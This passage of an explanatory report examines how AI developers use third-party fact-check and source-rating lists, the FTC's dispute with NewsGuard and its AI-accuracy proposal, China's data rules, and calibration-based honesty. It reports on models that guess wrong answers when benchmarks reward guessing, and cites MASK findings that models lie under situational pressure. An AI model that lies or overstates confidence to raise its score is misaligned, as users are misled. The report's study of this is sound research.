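| The same, with training data fixed three months before each refresh | 6 months | 20 |
| Rater takes eight months to overturn a bad verdict | 8 months | About 27 |

The last row uses PolitiFact's delay in the Yan case and assumes that all 40 verdicts were bad from the start. It applies to every use of the list, including guardrails, because a developer can't import a correction that the rater hasn't made. A guardrail with a one-day delay would still enforce about 27 bad verdicts on average.

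Ten overturned verdicts out of 2,000 is only 0.5%, but disputed claims attract attention. If users asked about each of those ten claims ten times as often as about each of the others, nearly 5% of questions on listed claims would concern an overturned verdict.

### What editing and unlearning can undo

A developer that finds a bad verdict in a fine-tuned model might try to remove it before the next refresh through knowledge editing, which changes the weights that store a particular association, such as the one between a country and its capital. This works best for replacing one short answer with another. A statement like "Scientists do not know where the virus came from" is harder to add because it has to affect the model's answers on related subjects, such as laboratory safety.

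The developer could instead train the model on many varied documents about the revision, which worked better than editing in Slocum and colleagues' tests. But the new training can damage the model's knowledge of similar facts unless the developer protects that knowledge, for example with Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation. Corrections from users can't replace this training, because models tend to defend what they learned from this kind of training.

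Unlearning aims to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain training examples. Approximate methods lower the probability of the old answer. This can suppress a verdict without erasing what produced it, so later fine-tuning may bring the verdict back. These methods also do not determine what the model will say instead. A model that has unlearned "The man-made claim is false" might call the claim true, refuse to discuss it, or give whatever answer it learned in pretraining.

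The only exact method is to retrain the model without the bad examples. That is expensive for pretraining but often practical for fine-tuning, where the dataset is small. Raza and colleagues used only about 32,000 examples. The developer would need a saved copy of the model from before fine-tuning and a record of which examples came from each listing. It could then remove the overturned listing's examples, repeat the fine-tuning and any later training, and test the new model on both the withdrawn claim and similar claims still listed.

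Changing the labels does not train the model on pages that were left out of its training data. A developer could add those pages by continuing to pretrain the existing model on them, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2 and news articles, instead of building a new model from scratch. The developer would first have to find the pages again, and some may exist only in old copies of the crawl.

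## Who can challenge a listing, and what have governments done?

A wrong listing usually stays until someone persuades the rater to change it. Publishers have the best chance of doing so, because users rarely know that a listing affected an answer, and developers buy lists partly to avoid checking claims themselves.

### Publishers

If a site seems likely to fail, NewsGuard asks its publisher for comment before issuing the rating. The publisher can later send new evidence or change its practices. When the Washington Free Beacon produced two webpages to dispute an example of a false claim, NewsGuard removed the example but did not change the site's score. NewsGuard's staff decide such disputes, and its published procedures do not appear to offer an appeal to anyone outside the company.

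False-claim lists are harder to challenge because there may be no obvious person to contest a listing. NewsGuard has no publisher to consult about the Merz story except the propaganda sites that spread it. In 2020, a virologist who thought the origin of COVID-19 was still an open question had good reason to object to a verdict of "false", but was not a rated publisher and might never have seen the list, which NewsGuard sells to companies.

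Anyone can complain about a member of the International Fact-Checking Network. The network's code requires members to correct their errors openly and to tell readers how to report a breach. Complaints concern the fact-checker's conduct, such as refusing to publish corrections. The network can end a membership, but it doesn't re-judge the disputed claim.

NewsGuard gave a failing rating to Consortium News, an American website critical of US foreign policy, partly over its articles about Ukraine. In 2023 the site's publisher sued NewsGuard for defamation. It also sued the US government, arguing that NewsGuard's contract with the Defense Department made the rating a form of official censorship. The publisher complained, among other things, that NewsGuard had faulted only a handful of articles, while the warning appeared beside everything in the archive. A federal judge in New York dismissed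 the case in 2025.

Such suits are hard to win in the United States. Defamation law covers false statements of fact, not opinions, and a score totaled from nine judgments about journalistic practice looks much like an opinion. A publisher that counts as a public figure must also show that the rater knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a censorship claim requires proof that officials were responsible for the rating.

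An entry in a false-claim list is closer to a statement of fact. But defamation law protects reputations, so if the entry accuses nobody in particular, probably nobody can sue over it.

### Users and developers

In 2023, a Bing Chat answer to Crovitz included NewsGuard's rating of the BBC as trustworthy, so a user who distrusted that rating could look it up. Users can't see most uses of a listing. A source filter removes pages before the chatbot generates its answer, and a fine-tuned model's output doesn't distinguish the rater's verdicts from other claims. A user can report a bad answer to the developer but can't tell which listing caused it, and the developer may not know either.

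The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a platform to tell users why it removed or demoted their posts, and to hear their complaints. No comparable rule seems to cover publishers whose pages a developer left out of training data.

A developer has more power than a publisher or user, because it can overrule single entries, add a second rater or let the license lapse, as Microsoft did. But it may be less free to explain what it did. NewsGuard licenses its ratings for a fee under private agreements, according to *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, a March 2026 ruling by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those agreements let a developer show a listing to the person it affects.

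Both the rater and the developer have reasons for secrecy. A rater can't easily sell a list that anyone can copy. A developer that published its blocked sites would invite the kind of letter that Senator Cruz sent to Microsoft, and would show propagandists which of their new sites the rater had missed.

### What would make a listing contestable?

A person challenging a listing inside a model would need four things:

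- **A public list.** Publishers need to know that they are on it, and experts need to see which claims it covers. If the full list has to stay private, the developer could at least let people look up a single site or claim.
- **Reasons.** The debunk should state the exact claim and the evidence against it, so that a challenger can dispute a particular fact.
- **Version records.** Each entry needs dates for every change, and the developer needs to record which version it used for which model. PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on the man-made virus in May 2021, so a model trained on its verdicts that April would differ from one trained in June.
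- **A route from appeal to retraining.** Someone has to be responsible for deciding the appeal, telling the developer, changing the model and testing the result.

Wikipedia's list of perennial sources provides the first three, apart from the developer's own records. Anyone can read it, each entry links to the discussions behind it, and the page history shows every change. NewsGuard writes detailed reasons but sells access to much of its data. The fourth is the hardest to provide because the rater and the developer are different companies. A publisher that successfully challenges its rating has no contract with the developer and can't make it retrain a model.

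The developer would also have to decide whether a listing stays in force during an appeal. If every appeal suspended a listing, the Pravda network could disable the guardrail by filing hundreds of objections, but if listings always stayed in force, a correct objection would have no effect until the rater decided. A reasonable compromise would be to mark a listing as disputed only when the appeal includes some evidence, and to have the model say that the verdict is under review.

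### The US government's dispute with NewsGuard

American officials have pressured NewsGuard through its customers, mainly in advertising. Advertisers use its source ratings to keep their ads off sites that might embarrass them, a practice called brand safety. A low rating can therefore cost a publisher money.

In a letter to technology companies in November 2024, Brendan Carr, who soon became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". The same month Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. President Trump made him chairman of the FTC in January 2025. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports Carr's letter and the events that followed.

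On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It contained 31 requests covering the period since January 2018, including some about NewsGuard's rating methods, customers, communications and finances. The FTC said it was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to withhold ads from certain publishers. An advertiser can avoid any site it likes, but competitors that agree to avoid the same sites may be breaking antitrust law.

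The FTC next placed conditions on the merger of two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. In June 2025 it barred the merged company from agreements with third parties that would steer advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, GB News and two conservative groups commented that this might not go far enough. In September the FTC expanded its definition of such viewpoints to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and adherence to journalistic standards, as Ferguson recounts.

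That wording covers most of what NewsGuard rates. Newsmax, which NewsGuard scored 20 out of 100, thus helped restrict the use of such ratings without showing that any of NewsGuard's findings about it were wrong.

NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages but objected to further requests. It asked the FTC to cancel the demand in January 2026, then sued in a Washington federal court on February 6. The company argued that the FTC was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its journalism, and that the demand was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. It asked the court to block both the demand and the Omnicom condition.

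In March, the FTC refused to cancel the demand. Ferguson argued that NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients with outstanding demands, that the others had not published the same journalism, and that NewsGuard had not changed its own speech in response. Staff had also dropped or narrowed many of the requests. These are fair points against the claim that the FTC singled out NewsGuard, but Ferguson was ruling on a challenge that cited his own statements as evidence.

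Ferguson also argued that the Omnicom order could not have caused the demand because it came later. That answers the claim about cause, but later conduct can still be evidence of an earlier motive. The new definition treats judgments of accuracy as political viewpoints, which makes it harder to believe that the FTC was concerned only about collusion.

A different judge in the same court had already blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. The FTC was also investigating that group over advertising boycotts. In August 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* that Media Matters would probably prove the FTC had retaliated against it (Chen and Moore, 2025). That October, an appeals court voted two to one to leave the order in place (MediaPost, *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media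 Matters*). Ferguson replied that Media Matters, unlike NewsGuard, had at least identified a particular article that it said provoked the investigation.

In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from directing clients' money according to judgments of accuracy or journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks. An advertiser can still choose to use NewsGuard, but these agencies can't apply its ratings by default. On April 16 the FTC told the court that the settlement had resolved the issues behind its demand, which it withdrew. NewsGuard responded that the settlement made matters worse by closing off more of its market.

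Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the FTC while the case continued. According to NewsGuard's lawyer, the judge said the company had not shown irreparable harm but could ask again. Friedrich had seemed doubtful about such harm at an earlier hearing, described in Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. The ruling did not decide whether the FTC had broken the law.

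NewsGuard appealed at once and asked for a fast decision in May. In June it argued that the FTC was restricting its speech by burdening its business financially, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). By early October an appeals panel had questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

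All of these measures concern advertising, not AI training. The four companies' settlements don't prevent an AI developer from licensing NewsGuard's data. One of the narrowed requests covered only customers that use the source ratings, so it would have left out an AI company that licensed only the false-claim list. Still, the dispute could affect developers indirectly. NewsGuard says its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from brand-safety services, and a rater with less money can check fewer claims. A developer might also avoid a supplier whose other customers had to negotiate with the FTC.

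### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC released a separate draft proposal that deals directly with AI, explaining when the agency might treat the design of an AI system as deceptive. The draft appeared in the Federal Register a week later as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump had ordered a statement on state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The two commissioners voted for the draft, and the public could comment until July 31, according to the FTC (2026).

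American law treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The FTC applies that test to AI in several steps, which Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out:

1. Companies market AI systems as tools for solving problems. In doing so they promise, openly or by implication, the best output they can reasonably produce.
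2. Consumers rely on that promise. The FTC cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. Consumers therefore expect a system to aim for accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
4. A company that deliberately steers the system toward a different goal, without adequate disclosure, is probably deceiving them.

The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The theory applies regardless of motive, including when a developer steers answers for profit or to comply with a state law. The FTC names a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems and argues that federal law overrides any state law that forces a company to deceive. Ordinary hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limits, generally do not count as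 deception.

A company could avoid the charge by telling users clearly and repeatedly that its system puts certain objectives ahead of their requests. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law-firm blog.

A policy statement creates no new legal duties. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes such statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC would still have to bring a case and persuade a court. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have issued a final version.

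### Could importing a list count as deception?

Under the most natural reading, it would not, because a developer that uses a false-claim list to reduce false answers is pursuing the goal that the FTC says consumers expect. Some listings will be wrong, but the theory concerns what a company aims for, not whether it succeeds.

In the Omnicom order, however, the FTC classed judgments about the accuracy of news as "political or ideological viewpoints". If it used the same definition for AI, a developer that filtered sources by NewsGuard score would count as steering its model by an ideological standard, even if every rating were correct. The FTC came close to this argument in February 2026, when, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, it warned that Apple News might be deceiving users through its selection of news.

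The developer's knowledge would probably matter too. Suppose a developer's own tests showed that a rater checked one party's claims three times as often as the other's, and that this had biased the model's answers. If the developer kept using the rater's list and advertised the model as neutral, the FTC would have a much stronger case and would hardly need a new legal theory. The same goes for a developer that knows a verdict is wrong but leaves it in the model because retraining is expensive.

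A developer could reduce the risk with a simple notice that users can check, such as "This assistant does not use sites that NewsGuard scores below 60." But the FTC may want a disclosure that the system puts something else ahead of users' expectations. A developer that licensed the ratings to improve accuracy would consider such an admission false.

### Objections to the proposal

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) argued in its comments that choosing what a model may say, and which sources it may rely on, is an editorial decision. It pointed to OpenAI's instruction that ChatGPT answer factual questions from "reliable sources", and relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case that treated platforms' choices about what to display as protected expression. On this view, a developer has a constitutional right to use NewsGuard's ratings, just as a newspaper editor may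 refuse to cite a tabloid. The ACLU accepts regulation of AI that makes decisions about jobs, housing or credit, because it considers those decisions conduct rather than speech.

Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), filed joint comments disputing the idea of "suppressing" accuracy. They argue that no unaltered, objective model exists for developers to suppress. A model fresh from pretraining reproduces patterns in text and has little practical use. Developers make it useful by choosing which answers to reward, so every finished model reflects their judgments.

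This is right about models as a whole, but it doesn't settle every case. The groups concede that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, and they accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial harm. That could include a case where a developer promises factual answers but secretly trains a model to repeat a claim the developer knows is false.

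Their stronger argument is that the standard's effect depends on who applies it. Today's FTC warns about answers that promote "equity", but a later one could use the same power against a model's treatment of vaccines or climate science. A developer that used a rater's list would then have both the rater and the FTC judging what is false, though only the FTC could sue.

The Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that laws like Colorado's threaten free speech, but objects to the agency becoming an "arbiter of truth". In the earlier cases the FTC cites, companies had made specific claims, such as a promise of no hidden fees, while AI companies' slogans about being helpful or "truth-seeking" are much vaguer. Cato also asks how the FTC would tell a mistake from willful manipulation. Even a developer that imported its list would find that difficult, since it may not know why the rater reached a verdict.

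These objections protect developers and raters from the government, but they don't help a publisher with a mistaken listing, because its complaint is against two private companies that the First Amendment also protects. Disclosure would help the publisher more. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think the government may be able to require companies to disclose plain facts, such as a model's training sources or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants wanted at least some transparency about system prompts. But a system prompt would not reveal a list that the developer had used for filtering or fine-tuning, so disclosing training sources would be more useful to the publisher.

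The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, was more sympathetic to regulation. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer-protection issue as they increasingly shape how Americans get information. Developers could address this concern by notifying users whenever an answer relies on foreign state media. The notice would identify where information came from, not whether it is true, so it would leave more of the judgment to the user. But developers would still need a list of state outlets compiled by someone, and publishers such as Al Jazeera and Voice of America could dispute their place on it.

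### Models that the US government buys

The government has more freedom to set standards for the AI it buys. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two principles for the language models agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

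In its December 2025 memo M-26-04, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending, told agencies to write these principles into purchasing contracts and to ask vendors for documentation about the model. Vendors must also give users, including federal employees, a formal way to report answers that break the principles, but this channel doesn't cover complaints about the outside organization whose ratings were used in training.

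The truth-seeking principle fits poorly with a list that labels every entry "false". A model that had learned from such a list to reject a man-made origin for COVID-19 outright would fail to acknowledge the uncertainty about the virus's origin, as would a model that repeated the White House's certainty about a laboratory leak. A vendor also has to decide which information is "reliable" before it can follow the principle, and it could rely on a rating organization for that decision.

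The neutrality principle allows judgments that users can readily see. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the executive order lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt. That would be enough if the prompt told the model to prefer highly rated sources. If the vendor applied ratings before or during training, it would need to disclose the list of ratings separately.

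### China's rules for training data

In China the state itself defines what developers must keep out of training data. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements, which later became the basis for a national standard.

Before collecting data from a source, a developer has to assess its content. If more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. The prohibited categories include pornography and terrorism, but also inciting subversion of the state and damaging the country's image.

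Like a pretraining filter based on source ratings, this rule excludes whole sources, including their permitted articles, but for a very different reason. NewsGuard has to argue that a claim is false, and a publisher can answer with evidence that it is true. Under the Chinese rule, an accurate report of official corruption might still damage the country's image, so its accuracy would be no defense. An American developer can also reject NewsGuard's verdict or hire another rater, while a Chinese developer has to follow the state's categories.

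The 2024 requirements also cover the finished model. Developers must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must prepare another 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Developers therefore can't comply by making the model avoid politics. It has to discuss the political system without producing prohibited content, which favors the official account.

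## How does this compare with honesty based on the model's own calibrated beliefs?

China's rules let the state decide what a model must not say, and a NewsGuard license gives a private company influence over what a model treats as false. A developer could instead train the model to estimate how likely a claim is to be true, using everything it has learned, and to report that estimate, so there would be no outside listing to license, appeal or withdraw. If a user asked whether Friedrich Merz staged the drone incidents, the model might answer that the story has about a 5% chance of being true.

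The developer would still need a way to tell good probabilities from bad ones during training. The standard tool is a scoring rule, a formula that compares a stated probability with the right answer.

### How the Brier score rewards a sincere estimate

The Brier score is the simplest common scoring rule. If a model gives a claim probability q, its penalty is

(a − q)²,

where a is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A model that states 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

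Take a model whose real estimate is 70%. It can state that number or a different one, and on its own estimate it should expect these penalties:

| Stated probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The sincere answer has the lowest expected penalty. This holds for any real estimate p, because

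p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model can't change the last term by changing its answer, and the term before it is zero only when q = p. Exaggerating by 20 points always adds 0.04.

The penalty must be squared because the plain distance between a and q would push the model toward false certainty. A model that was 70% confident would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if giving a sincere estimate always earns the best expected score. The squared penalty and log loss are both proper. A proper rule trains a model to predict whatever labels it is given, so the problem with training on a rater's labels comes from the labels, not the rule.

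### Four ways to measure a model's belief

To train or test for honesty, researchers need to know what a model believes. They have four main ways of finding out:

- They can read the answer probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so researchers can ask whether a claim is true and see how much probability goes to "true".
- They can ask the model to state its confidence, usually as a percentage.
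- They can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates.
- They can train a probe to estimate from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several on a model they had trained to answer questions after reasoning aloud. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets more confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probability of the answer's words had an AUROC of 0.72 but badly overstated the model's accuracy, because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning and then wrote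 it with near certainty. A probe matched the model's overall accuracy much better but barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, while agreement with three extra samples reached only 0.77 and 0.79. All the extra samples repeated the error in four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight. These are small numbers, but they show that measuring belief by repetition cannot distinguish a firmly held misconception from knowledge.

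Stated confidence has a weakness too, because it varies with the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues asked for it again in equivalent words, it changed by 4 to 8 points on average, which moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% cutoff. A trivial change in wording would therefore sometimes determine whether a chatbot that stayed silent below 80% gave an answer.

A high AUROC doesn't make a model calibrated either. A model that stated 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but still be far too confident. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale. It also found well-calibrated information about accuracy in the models' activations, but stated confidence followed a nearly unrelated direction within those activations. *LLMs Should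 Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise found that the pretrained model already has this information and that training mainly improves how the model puts it into words.

If this is generally true, a developer can improve a model's honesty about its confidence without teaching it any new facts. That would take much less work than training the model on verdicts one listing at a time.

### Wikipedia against the model's own confidence

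The idea that models can usefully estimate their own accuracy goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), from Anthropic. It found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates were better when the model first saw several of its other attempts. Models trained to predict whether they would know an answer could do so only partly on new kinds of question.

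In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) came close to directly comparing delegation with reliance on the model's own confidence. They had Llama-2 7B write several biographies of the same person and several answers to the same medical question, and split each text into single claims. In one version, software checked the claims against Wikipedia. In the other, the researchers turned each claim into a question, sampled the model's answers many times and used the agreement among them as a measure of its confidence. In both versions, they then trained the model to prefer the texts that scored higher.

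| Training | Correct claims, biographies | Correct claims, medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | About 70% | About 64% |
| Preference for the model's own confident claims | About 85% | About 70% |
| Preference for claims that Wikipedia supports | About 90% | About 78% |

Training with the outside reference produced more improvement on both biographies and medicine. Training with the model's own confidence produced about three quarters as much on biographies and about half as much on medicine, without anyone telling the model what was true. The researchers used Wikipedia both as the outside reference and to grade the results, which favored the model trained with it.

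Both versions taught the model to write fewer doubtful claims, not to report probabilities, so the experiment compares two ways of making a model more truthful and doesn't directly test honesty. Wikipedia covers biographies and diseases well, but it would probably have no entry on a rumor that began yesterday, and the model would have no settled belief about it.

### Why training rewards guessing

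Models assert much that is wrong, even if they have a fair idea of what they know. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76, but gives 24 false answers. A developer who trains for the score will end up with the second model. NewsGuard's "fail rate" creates the same incentive because it counts declined answers as failures.

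Pretraining tends to correct systematic errors in a model's probabilities. If a model consistently gave too much probability to some kind of text, lowering that probability would reduce its training loss. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

But good calibration at that stage doesn't prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model has to produce some date, and can avoid the error only by learning to say that it doesn't know.

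Their remedy is to put a confidence target in the test's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With confidence p, a model can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. With a penalty of one point, the honest model in the example would keep its 70 points and the guesser would fall to 52.

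### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues use the Brier score in training. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty.

With the Brier penalty, the model should still look for the best answer, even though it could avoid the penalty by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, while an absurd one earns nothing. With log loss instead of the Brier penalty, the 60% answer would earn about −0.07, so the model would do better to give an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

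The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that normally require two passages of text to answer. They removed one or both passages from many of the questions, so that the model had to recognize when it lacked evidence. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0.37 means confidence differed from accuracy by 37 percentage points on average.

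| Model | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tests, ordinary training worsened calibration, while the new reward roughly halved the calibration error.

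The 0.03 is less impressive than it seems, because a model that stated 62% for every question would be calibrated almost perfectly but would give users no way to know which answers to trust. This model did better, with an AUROC of 0.69, but it often could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its confidence was also still off by 21 points on unfamiliar questions, and a question about a new political rumor is unfamiliar.

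### Honesty under pressure

A model that can estimate its own confidence may still say something else when it has a reason to. *The MASK Benchmark*, by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), distinguishes this from error. The researchers first asked a model about a fact in several neutral ways and treated its consistent answer as its belief. Then they put it in a situation that encouraged a lie, for example by giving it a role with a stake in the answer. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the belief. To measure accuracy, they compared the belief with the correct answer.

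Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. No model was openly honest in even half the cases, although some of the other responses were evasions rather than lies. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may well have changed, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty is still useful.

A model fine-tuned to recite debunks of the stories on a false-claim list would also recite them in response to MASK's neutral questions, so MASK would record the debunks as the model's beliefs. To find out whether the model reasons as though a story were true, researchers would have to use indirect questions, as Slocum and colleagues did with their false facts.

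### How often leading models guess now

The guessing that Kalai and colleagues described in 2025 was still common in late 2026. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

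These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out the questions a model gets right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 6 of the other 10 has a rate of 60%. One that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 6 of the other 60 has a rate of 10%, though it gave the same number of false answers. The rate also doesn't measure calibration, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

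Even so, differences this large between leading models are unlikely to come from knowledge alone. Carbon led the firm's overall ranking that October, so developers can evidently build a capable model that doesn't guess often.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants for Claude. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's explanation that it gives honesty such weight because people will need to trust what AI systems tell them "both about themselves and about the world".

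OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on October 29, 2026 that the Model Spec, the public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, is now organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An update that August had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That covers users who ask why Merz staged the incidents, which assumes that he did.

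OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, came close to stating a scoring rule. It ranked a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score puts them in the same order if "no answer" counts as 50% confidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI both define honesty by what the model itself knows, and neither definition mentions a rating organization. They differ more on outside authority. Anthropic tells Claude that it may disagree with official bodies. In August 2026 OpenAI cited a rule calling for evidence from "reliable sources", which could be chosen from a rating organization's list.

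The COVID-19 case illustrates how the value of Anthropic's clause depends on the model's calibration. In early 2021, while Facebook was removing posts that called the virus man-made, a well-calibrated model following the clause could have said that the evidence pointed against manipulation but did not exclude it. A badly calibrated model following the same clause might contradict health bodies about vaccines, where they are right.

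The two documents also differ in style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and considers the new Spec similar in philosophy to the old one. Both documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), and a 50% guessing rate suggests that Claude doesn't fully match its constitution either.

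### Who marks the answers?

Every calibration result above depends on an answer key. Damani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference word for word, so a correct answer phrased differently would have counted as wrong. Meyer and colleagues had to check their trivia questions for mistakes in the key before reporting their main results. For trivia, these are minor problems that a careful researcher can fix.

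The correct answers used to score calibration are harder to establish for disputed claims. If a developer had trained a model's calibration in late 2020 on fact-checkers' verdicts, the model would have learned to confidently reject the claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. The developer would still have delegated the definition of falsehood to the fact-checkers, because the scoring rule would have used their verdicts.

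A developer can avoid this by training on undisputed questions, such as capitals and arithmetic, and hoping that the habit of accurate confidence carries over to other questions. This is the best argument for the calibrated approach, because the people who write the answer key never have to rule on Merz or the origin of COVID-19. The carryover is the weak point, though. The error of Damani and colleagues' model rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on other tests, even though those tests also had known answers. On a disputed claim, nobody can measure the error until the dispute is resolved.

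A rating organization's listing is easier to challenge than a model's own estimate because it comes with a debunk. A critic can find the sentence that is wrong and send in a document that contradicts it, as the Washington Free Beacon did. If a model gives a claim a 5% probability, the reasons it offers may not be what produced the number, and correcting them may not change it.

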